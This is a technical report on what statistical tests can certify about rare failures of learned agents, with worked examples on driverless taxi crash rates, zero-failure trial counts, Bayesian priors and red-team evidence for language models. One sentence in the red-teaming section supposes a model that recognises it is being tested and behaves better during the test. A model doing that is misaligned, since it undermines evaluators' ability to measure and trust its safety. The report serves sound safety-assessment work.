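# Guarantees for learned agents facing rare real-world events: what can be certified and what cannot

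## What would a guarantee about rare failures have to say?

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses actions based on what it observes, following a rule, called its policy, that comes from training rather than a programmer's instructions. Driving systems, warehouse robots and language models that carry out tasks on a user's computer are all learned agents. Engineers can usually measure how an agent performs under ordinary conditions, but they have much more trouble establishing how often it will fail badly when such failures are rare, because nearly all their data contain no failures.

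A scenario is one situation the agent may face, including the behaviour of everyone else in it, such as one taxi trip or one task that a user gives a language-model agent. Developers draw training and test scenarios from one probability distribution, the tested distribution. Customers' scenarios come from another, the deployed distribution, which nobody knows exactly. The failure probability is the chance that the agent fails in one scenario drawn from a particular distribution, so the number means little unless that distribution is specified.

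Take a driverless taxi service that wants at most one serious crash per million trips, where "serious" means that someone dies or suffers an incapacitating injury. The target is realistic. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same cities. Passenger rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 0.9 serious crashes per million trips of that length, so the target is roughly average human safety. Waymo's past rate is well below the target, at about 0.08 serious crashes per million rides even with the empty miles between rides included. The service in the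 example has a new policy with no such record, and it wants to know whether the policy meets the target before the public has ridden in it for hundreds of millions of miles.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The agent is safe" can mean that its average cost is low, that its failure probability is low, or that it never fails in any scenario of some set. Control engineers have long distinguished these meanings. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety constraints by strength. A hard constraint holds at every step, and a probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. The weakest level only encourages safe behaviour, for instance by keeping the expected total of a safety cost within a budget. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes expected-cost budgets as common in reinforcement learning,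 where an agent learns by trial and reward, and notes that they replace strict guarantees with average ones.

Suppose the taxi service scores each trip in penalty points for delay and discomfort, and charges 1,000 points for a serious crash. It compares two policies:

| Policy | Delay and discomfort, points per trip | Serious crashes per million trips | Mean penalty per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 1 | 5.001 |
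| Brisk | 3 | 100 | 3.1 |

The brisk policy has the lower average penalty but misses the safety target by a factor of 100. The cautious policy would have the lower average only if the penalty for a crash were more than about 20,000 points. A bound on the average penalty does limit how often crashes can happen. At 1,000 points per crash, an average of 3.1 points per trip allows at most 3.1 crashes per thousand trips, or 3,100 per million. For the same bound to guarantee at most one crash per million trips, the penalty would have to be 3.1 million points per crash.

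The problem here comes from mixing crashes with minutes of delay and giving the crashes too little weight, not from averaging itself. Failure probability is also an average in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as the average of a cost that equals 1 in an unsafe scenario and 0 in a safe one.

A bound on failure probability also needs a unit. He et al. list targets of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population for driverless car crashes, which are not directly comparable. The probabilistic constraint in Brunke et al.'s formulation applies to each time step separately. A policy that makes ten decisions a second takes 9,000 steps in a fifteen-minute trip, so a bound of one in a million per step guarantees only that the probability of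 failure per trip is at most 0.9 per cent.

A guarantee that covers every scenario in a set might rule out serious crashes on any dry road where pedestrians step out at least 30 metres ahead and walk no faster than two metres a second. No claim about those scenarios could be stronger, but it places no limit on what the agent does in any other scenario. If the set covers 99.9 per cent of real trips, the guarantee alone still allows serious crashes on up to 1,000 trips per million. The 99.9 per cent figure is itself a claim about the distribution of trips in deployment, and it needs separate evidence.

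He et al. argue that proofs covering all scenarios are infeasible for agents in complex environments, and that developers should instead prove that the probability of failure is below a threshold. The taxi service wants this kind of claim. But the hardest premise remains, because a proof about a probability needs a distribution. He et al. also point out that a simulated distribution that differs from the real one can lead testers to underestimate the risk.

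### The parts of a certificate

In this report, a certificate is a proved bound on failure or cost, together with the conditions under which it holds. A complete certificate for the taxi service might read, "With 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability is at most one in a million for trips from the distribution of last year's bookings in Phoenix, assuming that the test trips were independent and that the policy has not changed since." Leaving out the bound, the confidence level, the distribution or the assumptions would make the statement impossible to check.

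People often confuse the confidence level with the failure probability. Write p for the agent's true failure probability, ε for the bound and δ for the tolerated chance of error. The certificate then has the form

Pr(p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Pr refers to the luck of the test sample. With δ at 5 per cent, at most one test campaign in twenty would produce a bound below the truth. It does not follow that 5 per cent of trips go wrong. Nor does the certificate limit how bad p may be in the unlucky campaigns.

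Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark predicts, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about three crashes. It computes intervals by the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for counts of rare events. For three crashes in 271.3 million miles, that method gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. Asking for 99 per cent confidence raises the upper end to 0.040, although the cars' performance is the same. The distribution behind the interval is the mix of streets, weather and software that the fleet met up to June 2026, and the method assumes that crashes occur independently. Waymo's service area expanded over the period, so the interval describes a blend of conditions. Applying it to a new city or a new policy requires further argument.

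A bound can also be true but vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Many proofs limit the failure probability to the observed failure rate plus a penalty, which grows with the complexity of the policy or with the distance between test and deployment. This penalty can exceed 1. If an agent passes every test and the penalty is 1.4, the bound on its failure probability is 140 per cent, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. The limit of 3,100 crashes per million trips derived above is not vacuous, but it is still far too weak for the taxi service.

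### How far apart are two distributions?

Certificates that reach beyond the tested distribution need a measure of how far the deployed one may lie from it. Two measures recur. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio of their probabilities:

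KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

The average uses the probabilities of P, so the order matters.

Suppose trips differ only in whether a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000 in the tests and 1 in 100 in deployment. The total variation distance is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. The KL divergence of deployment from the tests is 0.01 ln(10) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014, and that of the tests from deployment is about 0.007. Now suppose the tests contain no such pedestrian at all. Total variation rises only to 0.01, but the KL divergence of deployment from the tests becomes infinite, because these trips have positive probability in deployment and zero probability in the tests. The KL divergence of the tests from deployment is still only about 0.01, so it doesn't show that the tests lack these trips. All the finite distances look small, but a total variation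 distance of 0.009 is 9,000 times the taxi service's crash target.

### Training against an adversary

One popular response to rare events is to manufacture them. In adversarial training, a second program makes the scenarios hard for the agent, and the agent learns to cope. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies this to driving and states the problem in a standard form:

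max over θ of [ min over ψ in Ψ of J(π_θ, P_ψ) ].

Here π_θ is the driving policy with parameters θ, P_ψ is the traffic that results when the adversary plays ψ, Ψ is the set of permitted adversaries, and J is the expected total reward. The inner minimum finds the traffic that gives the current policy the lowest expected reward, and the outer maximum finds the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. Without a limit on Ψ, the adversary would produce impossible traffic. The method therefore keeps the adversarial generator, the model that produces the hard scenarios, within a fixed KL divergence of a reference generator, which models ordinary traffic based on recorded driving.

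An exact solution would guarantee a minimum expected reward for every traffic distribution in Ψ. But expected reward is an average, and the reward combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions, so the brisk taxi policy could meet this guarantee too. Exact solutions are also often computationally infeasible, so in practice the two sides take turns improving.

Worst-case training reduces performance on ordinary cases. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes average-case training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but overly conservative. It proposes training for robustness to most disturbances rather than all, and its experiments used standard image-recognition datasets. For the taxi service, whether this approach was safe enough would depend on which disturbances it left out. If the neglected cases made up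 one trip in a thousand and the policy crashed in them, its crash rate would be a thousand times the target.

Finding failures is also different from measuring how often they happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines rare events as occurrences that are both important and atypical, and it treats finding them (exploration) separately from measuring their frequency (estimation). An adversary that finds 500 ways to crash the taxi has explored well, but the service still does not know whether those crashes together occur once in a thousand trips or once in a billion.

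### The long tail and the curse of rarity

Engineers often call all this "the long tail", an expression with two meanings. In driving it usually refers to the variety of rare events. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes this variety as seemingly endless dangerous scenarios of low probability. If 10,000 kinds of odd situation each occur on one trip in ten million, together they occur on one trip in a thousand. A policy that crashes seriously in 1 per cent of these situations has ten such crashes per million trips, which is ten times the target. Yet a tester would wait ten million trips on average to meet any particular kind.

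In finance and operations research, the tail is the extreme end of the distribution of losses. If an ordinary serious crash costs a million dollars and happens once in a million trips, it adds one dollar to the expected cost of a trip. A collision with a fuel tanker in a tunnel that costs two billion dollars and happens once in a billion trips adds two. The rarer event contributes more to the average, but a test of 100 million trips has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. *Safe Start* (2026) adds to the average cost a separate term for extreme risk, such as the probability of a catastrophe or the loss that only a tiny fraction of cases exceed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that an unlikely outcome with grave consequences may have to determine a driving decision, and that multiplying probability by severity can hide what the driver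 should do about it.

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the shape of the distribution, long-tailed or not, is "not essential", and that the difficulty comes from rare events in environments with a vast number of variables. This seems mostly right for a target stated as a failure probability, since only the total probability of failure matters, but it seems wrong for expected losses, where a rare but severe event such as a tanker fire can outweigh everything else.

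Their mathematical argument concerns training. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters most improve the average result, and the computer estimates that direction from a batch of scenarios. Divide the scenarios into ordinary ones and critical ones, with probability q for the critical kind, and suppose that the contributions of the ordinary ones average out to zero. They still add noise. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that replaces every ordinary contribution by zero. Both have the same mean, but the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/q times as large, which for q = 10⁻⁶ means a factor of a million. (They describe this growth as exponential in the rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ q, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/q.)

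The factor of 1/q also depends on the assumption that the squared gradient is on average as large in ordinary scenarios as in critical ones. Liu and Feng say this assumption fits best at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, a policy that has mastered ordinary trips may get little noise from them, which would shrink the factor. If q = 10⁻⁶ and each batch holds a thousand trips, only about one batch in a thousand contains a critical trip, and discarding the ordinary data does not add more critical trips.

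Rarity and dimensionality together are arguably the root difficulty, because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. He and colleagues, including Liu and Feng, give examples of each problem alone. Failures of offshore platforms are rare, but engineers can calculate them because the system is simple enough to analyse. Go has an enormous number of positions, but deep learning mastered it, and every game supplied a win or a loss to learn from. Driving has both problems. Statistical methods that deliberately sample rare events can lose accuracy exponentially as the number of variables grows, which is why, Liu and Feng argue, testers have mostly applied them to short stretches of driving with few other road users. Deep learning can handle many variables but needs examples. By Liu and Feng's account, the standard corrections for unbalanced data work up to about a thousand ordinary cases per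 rare one, while in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to one. This argument rests on the record of existing methods and does not prove that no method could overcome both problems. Progress also worsens the shortage of examples, because a service that makes its policy ten times safer must wait about ten times as long for the next failure to study.

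## How many failure-free trials does it take to bound a rare failure?

The most direct way to certify an agent is to run it on many scenarios from the tested distribution and count the failures. Suppose the taxi service's new policy has failure probability p, and its test trips are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A single trip ends without a serious crash with probability 1 − p, so n trips in a row do so with probability

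(1 − p)ⁿ.

A policy that misses the target may still get through n trips by luck, and n has to be large enough to make such luck unlikely. If p is greater than the bound ε, the chance of n clean trips is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ, the tolerated chance of error, and solving for n gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the service needs about 3.0 million trips without a serious crash (exactly 2,995,731) to establish a bound of one in a million. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 4.6 million. The same formula gives the bound for a given number of trials. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

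The derivation does not depend on how the policy works or on how many variables describe the traffic. Of the two difficulties that Liu and Feng identify, high dimensionality and rarity, only rarity matters here.

How long it takes to complete 3.0 million trips depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so a fleet of that size would finish within six weeks. A new company with 100 cars, each making 20 trips a day, would take about four years.

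A policy that meets the target can also fail the test. A policy with exactly one serious crash per million trips would average three in 3.0 million trips, and has only a 5 per cent chance of having none. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a policy needs a serious crash rate about 13 times lower than the target. A policy with Waymo's past rate of roughly 0.08 serious crashes per million rides would pass about 79 per cent of the time.

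A language-model agent with a certified failure rate of one in a million could still fail about 1,000 times in a billion tasks. For a 95 per cent chance of no failures in those billion tasks, its failure probability per task would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Certifying that takes about 58 billion failure-free trials, or 58 times as many runs as the deployment.

### What one failure does to the count

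If the test includes failures, the service can still certify the policy, but it needs more trips. With k failures, it must make the chance of seeing k or fewer as low as 5 per cent for any policy that misses the target. The Poisson formula for rare events gives these totals for a bound of one in a million:

| Serious crashes in the test | Trips needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
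| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

One crash adds about 1.7 million trips to the test, but the service has to decide before the test starts how many crashes it will tolerate. Suppose it plans for 3.0 million trips, has one crash, and then extends the test to 4.7 million, accepting the policy if there are no more crashes. A policy exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. If engineers change the policy in response to the crash, the new policy starts with no test trips.

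Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data in their error calculation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, derive one for AI evaluations, where a "success" means the model managed to do something dangerous. When the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average than a test of fixed size. They also find that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

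Their saving is relative to larger tests that tolerate some failures. It can't take the taxi service below 3.0 million trips, because any rule that accepts a policy after fewer clean trips would have more than a 5 per cent chance of accepting one whose failure rate is one in a million. Bounding several failure rates at once takes more trips. If the service wants ten separate bounds of one in a million, one for each kind of crash, and at most a 5 per cent chance that any of them is wrong, the standard (Bonferroni) correction allows each a 0.5 per cent chance of error. The service then needs 5.3 million clean trips.

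### How much a clean red-team test should change a belief

Developers of language models rely heavily on red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should move someone who is unsure whether a model is safe. The analysis compares two hypotheses, an unsafe model that produces harm at rate p_u and an acceptable one that does so at a lower rate p_s. After n independent prompts with no harmful output, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

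Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

A factor of 1 means that the test was uninformative, and a factor near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests. A test of that size with no failures is good evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. If the unsafe rate is one in 100 and the acceptable rate is one in 200, Λ is about 0.07, and someone who began at even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 7 per cent. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, Λ is 0.77 and the chance is still 43 per cent.

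One harmful output in the 520 prompts raises the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.54 at the lower pair of rates, but reduces them at the higher pair. At the higher rates, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful output is closer to what we would expect from the acceptable model.

The number of clean prompts needed for a given change in the odds, when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, grows in inverse proportion to the rate:

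| Unsafe rate | Odds cut by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts and that a result must at least halve the odds to count as informative. Under those assumptions, the boundary is an unsafe rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no failure-free benchmark within the budget is informative enough, however varied its prompts, and the developer needs another kind of evidence. This result, which Kaur calls an impossibility theorem, is relative to the budget. With ten million trials, the boundary would fall to 1.4 in ten million.

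These counts are larger than the zero-failure bound would suggest. To cut the odds of a one-in-a-million crash rate by a factor of 20, the taxi service would need 6.0 million crash-free trips rather than 3.0 million. It needs more because the rival hypothesis is a policy with half the target crash rate, which could also crash during millions of trips, so a crash-free record distinguishes the two less sharply. If the rival were a policy that never crashes, 3.0 million trips would be enough.

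A tester can also make each trial more informative instead of adding trials. If a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀, a failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 90 per cent and q₀ at 10 per cent, a single failed attack campaign cuts those odds by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts, at a harm rate of one in 1,000, would need about 4,400 clean responses to do the same.

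This is why attack success, the figure red teams usually report, is a poor measure of a test's value. A procedure that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of acceptable ones has a high success rate, but its failure against a new model would be no evidence about whether that model is safe. If it instead breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than one failed campaign of the sharper kind. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real red team. Here too, a hundred prompts from an expert count as one trial if each is written in response to the last answer.

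Three failed campaigns at 90 and 10 per cent would cut the odds that the taxi service's policy is unsafe by a factor of 729, without the 3.0 million trips. But to know those two percentages, the service would have to try its attacks on policies that it already knows to be above or below one serious crash per million trips, which it could learn only from millions of trips or some other method. For language models, the equivalent of an unsafe policy is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. If the model being tested recognises a test and behaves better during it, q₁ would also be lower than the rate measured on the reference model.

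### Certificates for conversations and for regulators

A language-model agent has whole conversations rather than answering single prompts, so a certificate for it needs a distribution over conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C³LLM, a method that builds this distribution from a graph. Each node is a question, and links join questions of similar meaning. A random process moves through the graph, and the questions it visits form a conversation. The method samples many conversations, counts those in which the model gives a catastrophic answer, and computes a confidence interval for the probability of a conversation containing such an answer.

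The distributions differ in how they choose the next question. Wang and colleagues use random nodes, paths along the links, and an adaptive version that accounts for the model's refusals. *Lumos* (2025), a language for writing such specifications, includes a three-turn version that draws the first question from all the nodes and each later one from neighbours the conversation has not yet visited. The model receives the full history at every turn.

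For the worst model, Wang and colleagues certified a lower bound of 70 per cent on the probability of a catastrophic response. This certifies that the model is dangerous, since it fails at least that often on conversations from the stated distribution. Such a certificate takes few samples because the failures are so common. If 80 of 100 sampled conversations went wrong, the exact 95 per cent interval would run from about 71 to 87 per cent. A hundred conversations without a failure would only give an upper bound of 3 per cent, which is 30,000 times the taxi service's target.

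None of these numbers is the failure rate that ordinary users would see, since the graph consists of questions chosen to elicit harm. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks in general. A clean result places no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two distributions, because all the harm could lie in a region that the test almost never samples and users visit constantly. When Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (Real attackers might of course be closer to the benchmarks than ordinary users are.)

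*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators adopt statistical certificates. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool then estimates an upper limit on the system's failure rate without access to its internals. It seems right to separate the political decision about how many deaths are acceptable from the measurement of the failure rate. The scheme does not cover deliberate attacks.

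The weak point is the statistical tool, RoMA. It randomly disturbs an input many times, records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to those scores, transforming them first if necessary. It then estimates the failure probability as the area in the tail of the fitted curve. This can produce a very small estimate from a modest sample with no failures, but only because the normal curve fills in the part of the tail where there are no data. A good fit to a few thousand scores is little evidence about a one-in-a-million event. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption does not always hold, for example for language models given text with random typing errors.

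A second tool, gRoMA, averages these estimates over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. The inequality holds for any independent values between 0 and 1, but because it is so general, it needs very many inputs when failures are rare. For a margin of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 1.5 trillion inputs, whereas the zero-failure bound requires 3.0 million failure-free trials.

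*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent body run two tests. The first resembles a human driving test, with set scenarios that the car passes or fails, and gives no failure probability. The second estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Collecting enough dangerous events on real roads could take billions of miles, according to the paper, so this test uses importance sampling, which makes such events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change.

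### What driverless fleets have shown

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, who asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Driving that far without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, showing that they were better would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths along the way.

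Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 almost reach the first of these figures. But Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its published rates, and its record implies about three crashes in the combined category. If none of the three was fatal, the 95 per cent upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just short of demonstrating the human rate. If all three were fatal, it would be 2.9. So whatever the split, the mileage does not yet show that these cars kill fewer people than the average American driver of 2013 did. (The comparison is rough, since the human figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and covers every kind of road.)

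The evidence is much better for serious crashes. The upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles is roughly 0.2 serious crashes per million rides, even counting the empty miles between rides. That is a fifth of the taxi service's limit. If a single unchanged policy had driven all those miles on the service's own mix of trips, the service could certify that the policy meets the limit.

*Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the fleet had driven 220 million miles with 45 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94 per cent. These figures also imply about three crashes, so the 51 million miles since the previous count apparently added none.

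More frequent events give proportionally narrower intervals. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo claims an 82 per cent reduction, which implies that its cars had around 185 such crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That is about 64 crashes, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The interval for serious crashes, 0.002 to 0.032, is far wider in proportion. A low rate of minor crashes is encouraging, but inferring the rate of serious crashes from it requires an assumption about how the two are related.

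The averages also hide large differences between cities. In Waymo's breakdown by city, the human benchmark for serious crashes was 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate was 0.00, against a benchmark of 0.15. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet's rate is below 0.15 takes 20 million miles in that city without a serious crash, which is why Waymo reports separate results only for cities where it has driven enough.

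Freeways are a harder case because Waymo's human comparison comes from surface streets. Public freeway rides in California began only in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. According to Sataua, this was the second such pause of the year, and the cars had kept entering construction zones after corrective work in the spring. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents do not affect the serious crash rate. That average was low over 271 million miles even though the cars had a repeatable fault in one kind of scenario.

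### Using what is known before the test

The zero-failure bound uses no knowledge of the policy beyond the test results, but engineers usually know more than that. For example, the car may have a simple emergency braking system, separate from the learned policy, that they have checked by conventional methods. A Bayesian analysis can include such knowledge in a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and then update that distribution with the results. "Confidence" then means the probability, given the evidence, that the failure rate is below the bound, whereas classical 95 per cent confidence means that a policy with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time.

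With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution over rates like one in 100 million. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states that with probability θ the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g, which is much stricter than the bound b to be certified. The assessor also states that the rate cannot be below some tiny floor, since tyres burst and engines fail whatever the software does. Infinitely many priors fit both statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the bound b.

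After n clean trials, that worst prior is simple. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g, so the goal is only just met, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate barely above b, where a bad policy looks as much like a good one as it can. The confidence that the rate is below b is then

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues take b to be the human death rate and g to be a hundred times lower. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars meet the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence in the bound, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the requirement is 476 million miles. The same formula, with a goal of one serious crash per 100 million trips, gives the taxi service's numbers:

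| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death, to match human drivers | Trips without a serious crash, for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 49 per cent | 275 million | 3.0 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 95 per cent | none | none |

The last row shows how heavily the result depends on the prior. By this calculation, an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure that the policy is a hundred times better than it needs to be has no reason to test it. The method protects against careless assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it can't check whether θ itself is reasonable. No amount of failure-free driving can support a bound stricter than g. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the analysis, describes finding grounds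 for strong enough prior beliefs as an unsolved problem.

The reduction in test miles also disappears if one person dies during the test. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death during the test would be almost impossible for a car that safe, so it is strong evidence that the car belongs to the bad group. By their formula, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. An assessor who could justify a higher floor would need fewer extra miles, so the choice of floor matters much more after a death than before one.

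### Correlated trips, new software and incomplete logs

All these counts assume that trials are independent. Suppose the taxi service completes its 3.0 million trips in one dry summer, but its policy crashes mainly on icy mornings. Because the trips share their weather, they are much less informative than the same number spread over several winters.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlated trials. If trials come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster, the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Kaur applies it to benchmarks, which often contain families of paraphrased prompts. If the correlation between each taxi's 25 trips in a day were 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4, and the service would need about 10 million clean trips instead of 3.0 million. However, the service would have to estimate ρ for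 serious crashes without having had any.

In conservative Bayesian inference, a long clean record can lower an assessor's confidence if the assessor doubts that the trips are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) find this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, where they give some prior probability to the idea that failures cluster, so that one failure makes another more likely on the next run. The effect arises because a clean record has two possible explanations. In the first, the policy is good and the trips are independent, with one crash expected per 100 million. The chance of a clean record is then 97 per cent after 3 million trips but only 37 per cent after 100 million. In the second, the policy is bad but its failures cluster perfectly, so if the first trip goes well, all the others do too. The chance of a clean record is then the same however long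 the test lasts, so a long enough clean record is more likely under the bad policy than under the good one.

A few isolated failures can therefore leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence against perfect clustering. The problem is smaller if the software might have no faults, since that would also explain a clean record of any length. But confidence still has a limit, which is about 93 per cent if the prior probability is 70 per cent for no faults and 5 per cent for clustered failures. Perfect clustering is an extreme hypothesis for taxi trips in different cars on different days, so the service could reasonably give it very little weight. It is more plausible for a test simulator that fails to register certain crashes.

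After a software update, an assessor must decide whether the old version's miles count for the new one. Zhao and colleagues add a second prior belief, the probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the safety requirement. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The same numbers apply when an unchanged policy moves to a new city, with φ as the probability that the new city is no more dangerous for it.

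More failure-free miles by the old version don't necessarily strengthen the case for the new one. Up to a point, they make both versions look safe. Beyond that, they suggest that the old version was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. This matters for Waymo's fleet record because the company's software and vehicles change constantly, as Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out to Sataua. A long series of versions drove the 271 million miles, and how much those miles count towards the latest version depends on how sure one can be that each update was harmless.

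Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted eight software reliability models to 528 occasions over 51 months when control of a Waymo test car passed back to its human driver. The forecasts were good enough to help plan further tests but unsuitable for certifying safety, because the latest update might have broken the trend of steady improvement, and the forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure.

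Bounding a failure rate also requires good logs. Kaur examines an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts for a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This supports a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that can lead to harm. But users receive individual responses, and the published numbers don't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

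Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides when a car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Whether the log separates these two kinds of failure makes no difference while it contains no failures, but can matter greatly after the first one. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further failure-free decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If it records a missed danger, and the assessor has set a lower bound on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each kind, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero permanently. This is because the assessor's assumptions then allow the belief that a good monitor fails only by raising false alarms, and under that belief a missed danger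 shows that the monitor is not good.

That result arises partly from assuming the worst admissible prior, and it disappears if the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each kind of failure. But an assessor with the vaguer log would never have discovered that this justification was needed, and would have certified the monitor based on a calculation that appeared conservative.

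## What can be proved about new environments of the same kind?

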